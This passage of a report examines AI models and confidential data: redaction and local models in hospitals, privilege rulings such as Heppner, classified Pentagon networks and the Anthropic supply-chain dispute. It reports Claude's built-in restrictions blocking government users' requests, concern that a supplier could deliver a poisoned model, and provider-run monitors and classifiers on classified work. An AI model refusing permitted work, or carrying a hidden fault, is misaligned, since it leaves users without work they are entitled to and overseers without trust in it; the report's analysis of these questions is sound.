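A patient can still be recognisable after every name is removed from their record. A note about a village's only vet, admitted with a rare infection, identifies her to anyone in the village. A combination of age, postcode and admission date can also identify a patient. Hospitals sometimes move all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the time between events. But Hellemans and colleagues warn that the pattern of weekdays and holidays can reveal the shift, since staff wrote 91% of the Antwerp notes from Monday to Friday.

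The risk can be small if a hospital invests enough in the process. Hellemans and colleagues describe how the University of California, San Francisco, gave more than 600 researchers access to over 130 million redacted notes. An external audit found no remaining identifiers in any category except dates, and estimated that shifted dates put fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk. Few hospitals will have an audited system like this. OpenAI says Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool and recommends human review for medical text.

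A hospital is safest if it both redacts the text and signs a business associate agreement (BAA). If the redaction tool misses a name, the agreement still covers the disclosure. Without one, the hospital would be sending protected data to a company with no right to have it. European hospitals generally need a contract in any case. Someone with additional information could link pseudonymised records back to a patient, so the GDPR still treats them as personal data in the hospital's hands.

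Redaction also has to happen before the text leaves the hospital, which usually means running a model locally. Burkin's model ran on one workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card and took 7.5 seconds per discharge summary. A hospital with that equipment could try using the local model for the original task instead.

### Whether local models are accurate enough

Local models are good enough for some narrow tasks. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small open model could match GPT-4o at reading reports of head CT scans and classifying any bleeding as new, several days old, old, or a mixture.

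The team started with Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, and trained it further in four ways. Two used real reports that GPT-4o had labelled, and two used artificial reports that GPT-4o had written. For each kind of data, one version learned to write out its answers and another to assign the categories directly. The team tested every version on 100 reports that three radiologists had labelled. The score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each of the four categories and averages the results, so rare kinds of bleeding count as much as common ones.

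GPT-4o scored 0.850. Gemma scored 0.667 before the extra training and 0.845 after learning to write answers from 2,000 real reports. Versions trained on artificial reports scored about 0.64, slightly below Gemma without the extra training. The improvement therefore depended on the training data, and a hospital may need a large collection of its own reports to get the same benefit.

Gemma's match with GPT-4o is convincing for this task, but the test was small. Only five reports described bleeding that was several days old and six described old bleeding, and even the best versions did poorly on old bleeding. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer hosted models had long since overtaken it. The local model still depended on GPT-4o, because the researchers sent it the real reports, with identifiers removed, for labelling. Besides privacy and cost, Mansuri and colleagues argue for running the finished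 model locally because a hospital has to validate its system again whenever a provider changes a hosted model.

Chuang and colleagues had similar success with dental notes. They trained small open models to pick out 19 kinds of information, such as diagnoses and procedures, and tested them on 1,000 notes. The best one, with 14 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.864. That could be good enough to find patients for a study, but a dentist would still need to check the results before using them in treatment.

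Open models did worse than a hosted model in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), which compared models at finding identifiers in notes about children with cancer. With a basic prompt, two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, found 98.3% and 96.9% of the identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hosted model, found a similar share but wrongly marked only 679 pieces of text, compared with 2,264 for DeepSeek and 3,251 for Kimi. The open models would have protected patients about as well, but would have removed much more of the medical content.

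A general-purpose local model can also perform worse than a simpler local one. In the Antwerp study, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, found 84.2% of the identifying text in hospital notes and 60.8% in general practice notes. The hospital's specialised model did better on both and was about 600 times faster on the hospital notes. The researchers had put little work into Qwen's prompt, so it could probably do better, but a hospital that simply downloads a model and starts using it would have done similarly little work on the prompt.

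Nixon and colleagues tested local models on writing code to clean up survey data on young people's health, education and income. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, fully completed 75% of the tasks. A researcher could check the code and correct the rest, but most of the errors were variables with wrong values, which are harder to notice than missing ones.

All these tasks involve finding, sorting or tidying information that is already in the records, so a good score on head scans is little evidence that a local model can draft a discharge letter or suggest a diagnosis. A hospital that can lawfully sign a BAA should compare a hosted model with a local one on a sample of its own notes before it accepts a less accurate model for the sake of confidentiality.

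## Courts, lawyers and confidential case files

Some legal protections for clients' documents last only while the documents stay secret, so a lawyer who shows such a document to an outsider can give the other side in a lawsuit the right to read it. By contrast, a patient's notes remain legally confidential even if a hospital sends them to the wrong company, though the hospital may have broken the law.

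### What has to stay secret

Lawyer-client privilege lets a client refuse to reveal what they and their lawyer told each other. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) gives the usual American test: the communication must be between a client and a lawyer, intended to be confidential and kept so, and made to get or give legal advice. A client who voluntarily shares the communication with a third party generally loses the privilege, which lawyers call waiver.

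The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes, drafts and plans. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti explains that a party waives this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands. Even without a waiver, an opponent can sometimes get the material. New York, for example, allows this if they show a substantial need for it and can't obtain the equivalent without undue hardship.

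Courts also hold files that a judge has sealed, and juvenile files that a statute closes to the public. If a clerk leaks one, it remains legally confidential, but the harm can't be undone. Judges' deliberations are secret too. German judges, for instance, must by law stay silent about deliberations and votes even after they leave office.

### The Heppner decision

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. He argued that the documents were privileged because he had given Claude information from his lawyers, had created the documents in order to talk to those lawyers, and had later given them the documents.

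Rakoff rejected the claim in February 2026. He held that the documents were not communications with a lawyer, since Claude isn't one, and that this alone defeated the privilege. He also held that they were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to collect inputs and outputs, train on them, and disclose personal data in disputes even without a subpoena. Any privileged information that Heppner typed into Claude lost its protection because he had shared it with Anthropic.

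Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had used Claude to get legal advice. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it, Claude might have counted as something like a lawyer's agent, as an accountant or other expert can. They hadn't, so the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. The work product claim also failed because the lawyers had not directed him to use Claude. In Rakoff's view, that doctrine protects lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when Heppner wrote them.

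The provider's terms therefore mattered to one part of the privilege test. The absence of a lawyer's direction mattered to another part and to the whole work product claim, so better terms alone would not have protected Heppner's documents. A local model might have helped him somewhat more, because it would have involved no third party. Rakoff distinguished the documents from confidential notes that a client writes for a lawyer because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. But with a local model the work product claim would still have failed, and the FBI would have found the same documents, because it took them from Heppner's home and not from Anthropic.

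The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions that the decision left open, including what would happen if the tool were not public, the privacy policy were different, or a lawyer had asked the client to use AI. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the decision's reasoning flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal help that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff on privilege, arguing that a user converses with such a tool. The translator example is a good objection to Rakoff's point about confidentiality, but it doesn't answer his point that the lawyers had no part in the work.

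### Decisions going the other way

On the day Rakoff announced his ruling in court, Patti reached a different result in Michigan. Sohyon Warner was representing herself, and her opponents' lawyers requested everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Patti refused, holding that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", so using one did not disclose her work to an opponent. He had already found most of the request too late, so his reasoning about AI was an alternative ground for refusing it.

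The fullest reply to Rakoff came from the magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, an employment case in Colorado. She pointed out that the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by "a party" and contains no requirement that a lawyer direct the work. Heppner was a defendant in a criminal case who had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas somebody who represents himself is both client and advocate. She also doubted that sending words through a company's computers ends all privacy, since that would mean nobody with a Gmail account had any. Her reading fits the text of the civil rule better than Rakoff's does, though he was not applying that rule.

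Other courts have followed her. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions in about four months, all from trial courts and none yet reviewed on appeal. One extends the protection beyond people without lawyers. In June, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), a judge privately reviewed ChatGPT conversations that a company had withheld and ruled that a non-lawyer's chats can be work product. He protected most of them but ordered the company to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

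These rulings mostly protect work product, so they offer little protection to a client who pastes a lawyer's letter into an AI tool. Attorney-client privilege is easier to waive than work-product protection, and Patti's order cites the rule that voluntary disclosure to a third party waives the privilege.

Expert witnesses get less protection. Baker Donelson describes a case against Shell in which the court ordered the disclosure of an expert's prompts because how she narrowed down the documents was part of her method. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a district judge's ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents are part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. An expert who uses a local model would have the same duty to disclose prompts, and would need to set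 up the model to save them.

### The English warning about "open-source" tools

An English tribunal has been stricter than any of these courts. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a case about false citations in an immigration claim, the Upper Tribunal wrote that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them on the internet in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. A lawyer who does this should expect to be reported to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and perhaps to their own regulator.

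Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* notes that ChatGPT is a proprietary hosted service, so the label "open-source" is wrong. The tribunal seems to have meant "open to the public". Someone who takes "open-source" literally might avoid an open-weight model on the firm's own computer, which sends no data out, and choose a closed model that sends whatever is entered to a provider.

The barrister Peter Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, questions whether uploading a document puts it in the public domain. His doubt is justified, since a prompt normally goes to the provider's servers and logs, where the public can't search for it. Uploading the document is still a breach of confidence if the client never agreed to it. Closed tools that don't make information public also carry risks, since they may store documents for weeks and let the provider's staff read them. The tribunal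 was therefore too generous in its view, quoted by Goodwin (2026), that such tools can summarise documents "without these risks".

### How stored prompts become evidence

On May 13, 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting conversations during The New York Times' copyright case. The newspaper wanted to preserve possible evidence, and a district judge upheld the order on June 26, according to Gülen (2025).

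The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and the API for customers without zero data retention (ZDR), as The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* reported. The order therefore covered law firms that used the API on default terms, even if they had no connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI's list of exemptions, which Willison reproduced, included ChatGPT Enterprise and the Edu plan for universities.

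The order did not cover customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had not stored their prompts and so had nothing to preserve. It also excluded Enterprise customers, but they were less protected, because their service does store conversations and a different order could have included them.

The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the newspaper was still demanding a set of user data from April to September of that year. The court has since considered a separate demand for chats as evidence, and National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) reports a ruling that 20 million ChatGPT logs were likely subject to compelled production.

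An opponent can also seek one person's chats from the AI provider. In New York, plaintiffs in a business dispute subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers in the chats of John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), state judge Rhonda Fischer blocked the subpoena because she found the Colorado reasoning persuasive. Recchio had to find out about the subpoena and fight it, and a court could still order OpenAI to produce the records later.

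With a local model, no provider holds a copy that a court can order preserved or an opponent can demand. The organisation still holds whatever the model logs, and a court can order it to keep and produce those logs like any other document. Before a dispute begins, a law firm should decide how long to keep prompts, because deleting them afterwards may be misconduct. It is also unsettled whether someone suing a provider could demand logs that the provider's safety system keeps on a customer's servers.

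### What courts and bar bodies allow

In the Colorado case, Dominguez Braswell let the plaintiff keep his AI conversations private but made him name any tool he had used with the other side's confidential documents. He had proposed allowing any "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose terms ruled out training and human review. She found this too vague, and barred both sides from putting confidential documents into an AI tool unless a contract with the provider meets three conditions:

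1. The provider may not store or use the inputs to train or improve its model.
2. It may not disclose them to anyone else unless that is essential to delivering the service, and then only to companies under equally strict duties.
3. It must delete the confidential information on request.

The user must also keep written proof of these terms. Dominguez Braswell accepted that this rules out most, if not all, cheap mainstream tools and will hurt people without lawyers most.

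Business terms usually meet the first condition. The third is harder to meet, because a provider that may keep flagged text for two years can't easily promise to delete it on request. Running an open-weight model on the user's own machine serves the purpose of all three conditions, but they are written for a provider under contract, so a careful litigant would ask for the court's approval before using one.

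According to Baker Donelson, the court in the *Harcros Chemicals* litigation barred the parties from uploading any of the other side's documents, even those not marked confidential, to open AI tools, partly because nobody can retrieve data from a trained model. The court allowed closed, secure tools. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* notes that the penalty for breaking such orders is still uncertain.

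General guidance draws much the same line between public and controlled tools.

- In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells lawyers to get a client's informed consent before they put the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. California's court rules require any court that permits generative AI to forbid staff and judges from entering confidential information into public systems. New York's new rule on AI, Part 161, took effect on June 1, 2026, according to Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York*, and Fischer warned Recchio that he could face sanctions for ignoring it.
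- In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance of October 2025 tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world. It points them to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which they can reach through their official accounts under business data terms.
- In Australia, the Supreme Court of New South Wales has had a stricter rule since early 2025. Lawyers may not put subpoenaed documents or material under a suppression order into generative AI unless they are satisfied that it will stay in a controlled, confidential environment, serve only that case and train no model.

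None of these rules requires a local model. A court or law firm that chooses one is usually either exceeding its regulator's requirements or handling a file with stricter terms of its own.

### Models that courts control

The justice ministries of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia have worked with the Technical University of Munich and the University of Cologne on a language model for the German justice system, known as GSJ. It is meant to help judges and prosecutors with long texts and routine drafting while remaining under the justice system's control. The ministries avoid depending on a provider's terms, but they have to pay for the development, hardware and updates themselves. Public control is not evidence of accuracy, so judges would also need to know how often the model gets a case file wrong.

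The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses its own software to help staff remove names from judgments before publication. Niklaus and colleagues (2023) tested small language models for this task and found that further training on legal text raised the F1 score by more than 5% over existing models. As with hospital notes, a small specialised model can do well at finding names. Summarising a disputed case is much harder because it requires judging what matters.

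State control also raises a problem that hospitals don't have, because a justice ministry belongs to the executive and its technicians may be able to read what judges type. For this reason, judges in the German state of Hesse objected to a state data centre running their network. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice accepted central administration only with binding rules on access to judges' documents and a role for judges in checking compliance. A court-run model needs similar rules for its logs, since a judge's prompts can reveal which way the judge is leaning.

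### A judge with a sealed file

Suppose a family judge has a sealed 400-page file about where a child should live. It contains a psychologist's report and letters between the mother and her lawyer, which the judge is reading privately to decide whether they are privileged. The judge wants a summary and a list of weak points in each parent's evidence.

| Question | Consumer chatbot | Contracted cloud service | Court-run model |
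|---|---|---|---|
| Does it respect the seal? | No | Only if the law and the order allow a contractor | Yes, if only authorised staff have access |
| What happens to the mother's letters? | The provider gets them without her consent | The provider gets them under a duty of confidence | They stay within the court |
| Who could see the judge's thinking? | The provider, and perhaps its reviewers | The provider, within the contract's limits | The court's or ministry's technicians |
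| Who could face a demand for the prompts? | The provider | The provider, with little to hand over under ZDR | The court |

A consumer chatbot is unsuitable for a judge working with a mother's privileged letters. The privilege belongs to the mother, so the judge can't waive it, but uploading the letters would still expose them and might force her to argue about waiver.

The cloud service is harder to assess. If the judge sealed the file, the judge may be able to amend the order to allow a named service under strict terms. If a juvenile statute closed it, the judge can't add an exception to the statute. The court's administration should also have approved the service specifically for sealed material, with zero data retention and no human review. An enclave, which aims to hide data from the machine's operator, could reduce how much the court still has to trust that operator.

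The court-run model protects secrecy best if the court has restricted its logs. The judge should first try it on closed cases with known outcomes, and should leave the mother's letters out of the summary until deciding whether they are privileged. The judge still has to read the psychologist's report, because a summary that omits one of the psychologist's reservations could affect where the child lives.

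## Intelligence agencies and classified networks

The networks that hold secret intelligence reports don't connect to outside services, so an analyst can use a model on those reports only if someone installs it on the network. She can't get an exception like the one a judge can sometimes make by amending an order to let a cloud company handle a sealed file. The installed model can still be closed, and in the United States, where most of the public evidence comes from, it often is.

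### How a classified network works

Governments grade secrets by how much damage a leak would do, and keep different grades on separate networks. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who lists the main networks at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War). One network holds controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. SIPR carries Secret material and JWICS carries Top Secret. Special access programs further limit a secret to a short list of approved people. The Pentagon also grades cloud services by impact level. IL4 and IL5 cover controlled unclassified information, IL6 covers Secret, and IL7 is a less formal label for material above Secret.

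Getting a model onto a classified network takes several steps.

1. The government clears the supplier and its staff. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance as a company followed 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A cleared person also needs a reason to see each particular secret, so a Top Secret clearance doesn't open every Top Secret file.
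2. Officials accredit the site and the machines. They inspect the building and the computer system, and a senior official accepts the remaining risk in writing.
3. Staff carry the software in. Nobody inside can download a model, so they collect the files outside, check that these match the supplier's originals and scan them for malicious code. They then move them across on approved media or through a device that lets data travel in one direction only.
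4. The customer tests the model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon evaluated each new version of Claude before approving it, and compared its responses with earlier results and with human ones. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests.
5. Reviewers control what leaves. An answer written on a Secret network may contain secret facts, so somebody has to check it before it moves to a lower one.

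A classified network can link many offices and include a cloud. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run data centres for these networks with security-cleared staff and no connection to the public internet. People in government call such a cloud "air-gapped" even though thousands of users may reach it from their desks.

### Why a question can be secret

Fortune (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks an AI assistant for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The assistant searches a walled-off library of classified reports and passes the relevant ones to a commercial model, which writes the answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, doesn't require training the model on the reports.

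Suppose a naval intelligence analyst asks a public chatbot how long a warship needs to sail from one particular port to another. She has attached no document and revealed no secret fact, but anyone who can trace the question to her office learns what the office is studying. Redaction can help a hospital, but it doesn't help here because the analyst's interest is itself the secret. A zero data retention contract isn't enough either, since the provider's machines still have to process the question.

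Harmless records can also become secret when somebody combines them. A fuel order, a list of cancelled holidays and a request for cold-weather clothing may each be unclassified, but together they could give away the date and destination of a deployment. The 2009 US executive order on classification lets officials classify a compilation if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't.

Language models make it easy to compile unclassified records into classified information. An analyst who gives a model a thousand unclassified records may get back a paragraph that belongs on a Secret network. She may not notice, and the model may not flag it. The log of an agency's questions to a model is also a compilation, and probably one of the most revealing the agency holds.

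Access rules also give agencies a reason to prefer retrieval to training. A retrieval system can check whether a user may see each report before passing it to the model. A model trained on reports from several programs has no such check, so it could reveal facts from a program the user isn't cleared for. An agency would have to classify the trained weights at least as highly as the reports.

### Closed models on classified networks since 2024

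None of these rules requires open weights. A supplier can keep its weights private while cleared staff run them on isolated machines.

In 2024, Microsoft built an isolated version of its generative AI for US intelligence agencies. The University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft’s Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis* described it as the first major language model separated from the internet. US intelligence and defence agencies have also used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Oracle offers language models in its Top Secret cloud regions, and OpenAI's closed weights run at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

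Computing power was an early limit. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2024), said the department would have to signal how much classified cloud and on-premises computing it expected to need.

More suppliers signed up in 2026. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified use on February 27, and Google followed in April. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* then announced deals with eight companies, each covering IL6 and IL7. The table shows each supplier's latest public position, from reports in August and September.

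| Supplier | GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Agreement for IL6 and IL7 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, since August 31 | Agreement for IL6 and IL7; in use in the Maven system |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Grok, since August | Agreement for IL6 and IL7; in use in the Maven system |
| NVIDIA and Reflection | Not listed | Agreement for IL6 and IL7 |
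| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle | Not listed | Agreement for IL6 and IL7 |
| Anthropic | None | About 90% of work moved to other suppliers by September 10 |

An agreement doesn't mean analysts can use the model yet. In late September, the official quoted by Harper said the Pentagon was still going to spread the strongest models to SIPR, JWICS and special access programs. The clearest case of classified use is Maven, an intelligence and targeting system built by Palantir. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Maven had switched from Claude to other models months earlier.

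The position of the intelligence agencies is less clear. OpenAI's agreement excludes intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), unless they sign a new agreement. News outlets reported in April that the NSA was starting to use Mythos, an Anthropic model, while the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic from its systems.

### Open weights that an agency can own

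In June 2026 Palantir began offering government agencies NVIDIA's Nemotron open-weight models for air-gapped systems. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an agency can run the models on its own infrastructure, train them on its own data and keep the resulting weights.

An agency that owns its model's weights keeps the model if a supplier declines to renew a contract, unlike a customer of a classified cloud. The agency still depends on Palantir for the software around the model, and on NVIDIA if it wants newer models or chips.

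NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* also argues that customers can trust open models because they can inspect them. This is only partly right, because an agency can study a model's weights, but nobody has a reliable way to find a hidden behaviour by looking at them. The paper further claims that strong open models can deliver frontier-level capabilities with the right software around them. NVIDIA sells the hardware, so an agency should test that claim on its own work.

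The idea of running open models without internet access predates Palantir's offer. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *On-Premises Generative AI* (2023) presented a small software package that let researchers use language models without sending data out. In *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argued that air-gapped AI is a strategic necessity now that so many models run in the cloud. Their argument is a good reason to avoid public cloud services, but not to avoid closed weights.

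Home-built systems had limited reach at the Pentagon. The official quoted by Harper said that about 80,000 people there used generative AI when it relied on "homebrew, bespoke models", compared with 1.7 million who have now used GenAI.mil. Much of that growth must come from the passage of time and pressure to adopt AI, so it is weak evidence about the quality of open models. But it suggests that most staff will use a good tool if it is already on their computers.

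### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

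The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic under one law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other. According to MeriTalk, the combined effect is that Anthropic can't have Pentagon contracts and defence contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies may still buy from Anthropic. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

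### The argument over a supplier's veto

The government's main argument is that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche put it. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The appeals court's majority likewise held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

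Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Officers can hardly rely on a phone call during a missile attack, although they can plan around a fixed rule. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix the problem.

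The government's weakest argument was that Anthropic might also sabotage Claude. Michael first warned that the company might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. The evidence in Lin's case was that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version. That risk is real, because testing might miss a well-hidden fault, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

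Anthropic bases its case for keeping its limits on what it knows about the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. An agency could then stay within "all lawful uses" while doing something Congress had never considered. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) says that without new laws, these contracts may remain open to loopholes.

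Reliability is the stronger argument for a supplier, since a manufacturer normally knows better than its customer where a product fails. Surveillance law is a matter for Congress, and a private contract is a poor substitute for legislation, though it may be the only one available for now. The two sides could have settled their dispute without a court. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply decide not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

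### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out a different approach. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and says it kept technical control. It lists three uses it won't support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Its safeguards work as follows:

- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI does not install them on edge devices, such as drones, where they could guide a weapon without a connection.
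- OpenAI runs the safety classifiers, can update them, and says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved.
- The company can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

On paper, this gives OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Anthropic's usage limits were purely contractual, and it had no means of enforcing them. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic, which had two written bans, and signed with OpenAI, which says it can run filters on classified work. The Pentagon evidently objected more to the wording of the bans than to a supplier having safeguards.

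The wording of OpenAI's contract is looser than the company's list of limits. The contract forbids the model from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes won't loosen the limits. In the published text, however, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date that clearly fixes which version applies. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was writing about a competitor that had just won the business.

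Google kept less control than OpenAI. According to Axios, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI retained "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google can't veto any use and that the contract's other language is only aspirational.

OpenAI's arrangement also reduces secrecy. A flagged prompt is of little use unless someone with a security clearance can examine it, so an agency that accepts the filters lets a few of the supplier's employees see some of its most sensitive questions. That may be a reasonable trade, because the agency has vetted those employees and the text stays on its network. Classified work and provider-side detection can therefore coexist, at least in a cloud.

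### The strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 120 children. US Central Command was using Maven, which at the time ran Claude and other AI tools to suggest targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half.

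In June, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used", he said (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026). He added that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

The Next Web rightly objects that those statements are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic doesn't know how the Pentagon used Claude, it can't know whether a person made a real decision about this target. Amodei could fairly say that the Pentagon's rules require a human decision, but he can't check whether anyone followed them. The pace of the strikes makes this a practical concern. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, warned that human approval could become little more than a "rubber stamp".

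He does not know because Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon or to a contractor and could see neither the prompts nor the risk scores. The company learned what it did second-hand. When one of its executives asked a software vendor about Claude's part in a different operation, the Pentagon took the question as a sign of hostility and later used it to justify the supply chain label. Amodei had by then told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

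Only the Pentagon could establish what Claude did, using whatever logs Maven kept. In June, the Pentagon was still investigating the strike and had published nothing. Amnesty International USA reports that a Senate committee backed a bill limiting Hegseth's travel funds until he released the findings. A supplier with OpenAI's terms might know more, but it would probably have to keep that information secret.

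### Delays, older models and support

Isolation also makes the models harder to use and keep current. Suppliers can't patch a language model as they would ordinary software, so they train a replacement, which the customer then tests.

Approval can take months even for unclassified systems. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, after what Tucker (2026) describes as months of security testing in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Delays are likely to be longer on classified networks, which have stricter rules, though the Pentagon doesn't publish them. A delay of a few months matters because the leading companies release new models every few weeks, and it uses up part of the lead that closed models have over open ones. Open weights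 need testing too, but an agency can download them and start testing on the day of release, without negotiating a contract.

Changing suppliers takes even longer. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. On September 10, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it.

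An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it achieved as much as four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it concerns the unclassified platform, GenAI.mil. The official mostly blamed the platform's lack of API access and its inability to work inside an email inbox. A better model alone wouldn't add those features. Users on classified networks may have a harder time, because every tool a model connects to needs its own approval.

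Computing power is also short. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September that the department lacked capacity and should choose models of the right size for each job. Public cloud customers can often rent more machines for a busy week, but on a classified cloud the extra machines must already be in an accredited building.

When something breaks, the supplier's ordinary support staff can't log in. The agency can wait for one of the supplier's few cleared engineers, or it can try to reproduce the fault outside with an invented example. Sometimes the fault appears only with the real document, and then the agency can't show the supplier what went wrong.

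## Closed models in a private cloud or on the customer's servers

Few organisations could build a network like the Pentagon's, but a hospital or bank can get some of the same separation by using a closed model in a private cloud. A few large organisations can now have a closed model installed in their own building. Both options let a customer limit who reads its documents, but give it little control over how long it can keep using the model.

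### What a private cloud isolates

A cloud company that sells a "private" AI service usually combines four measures.

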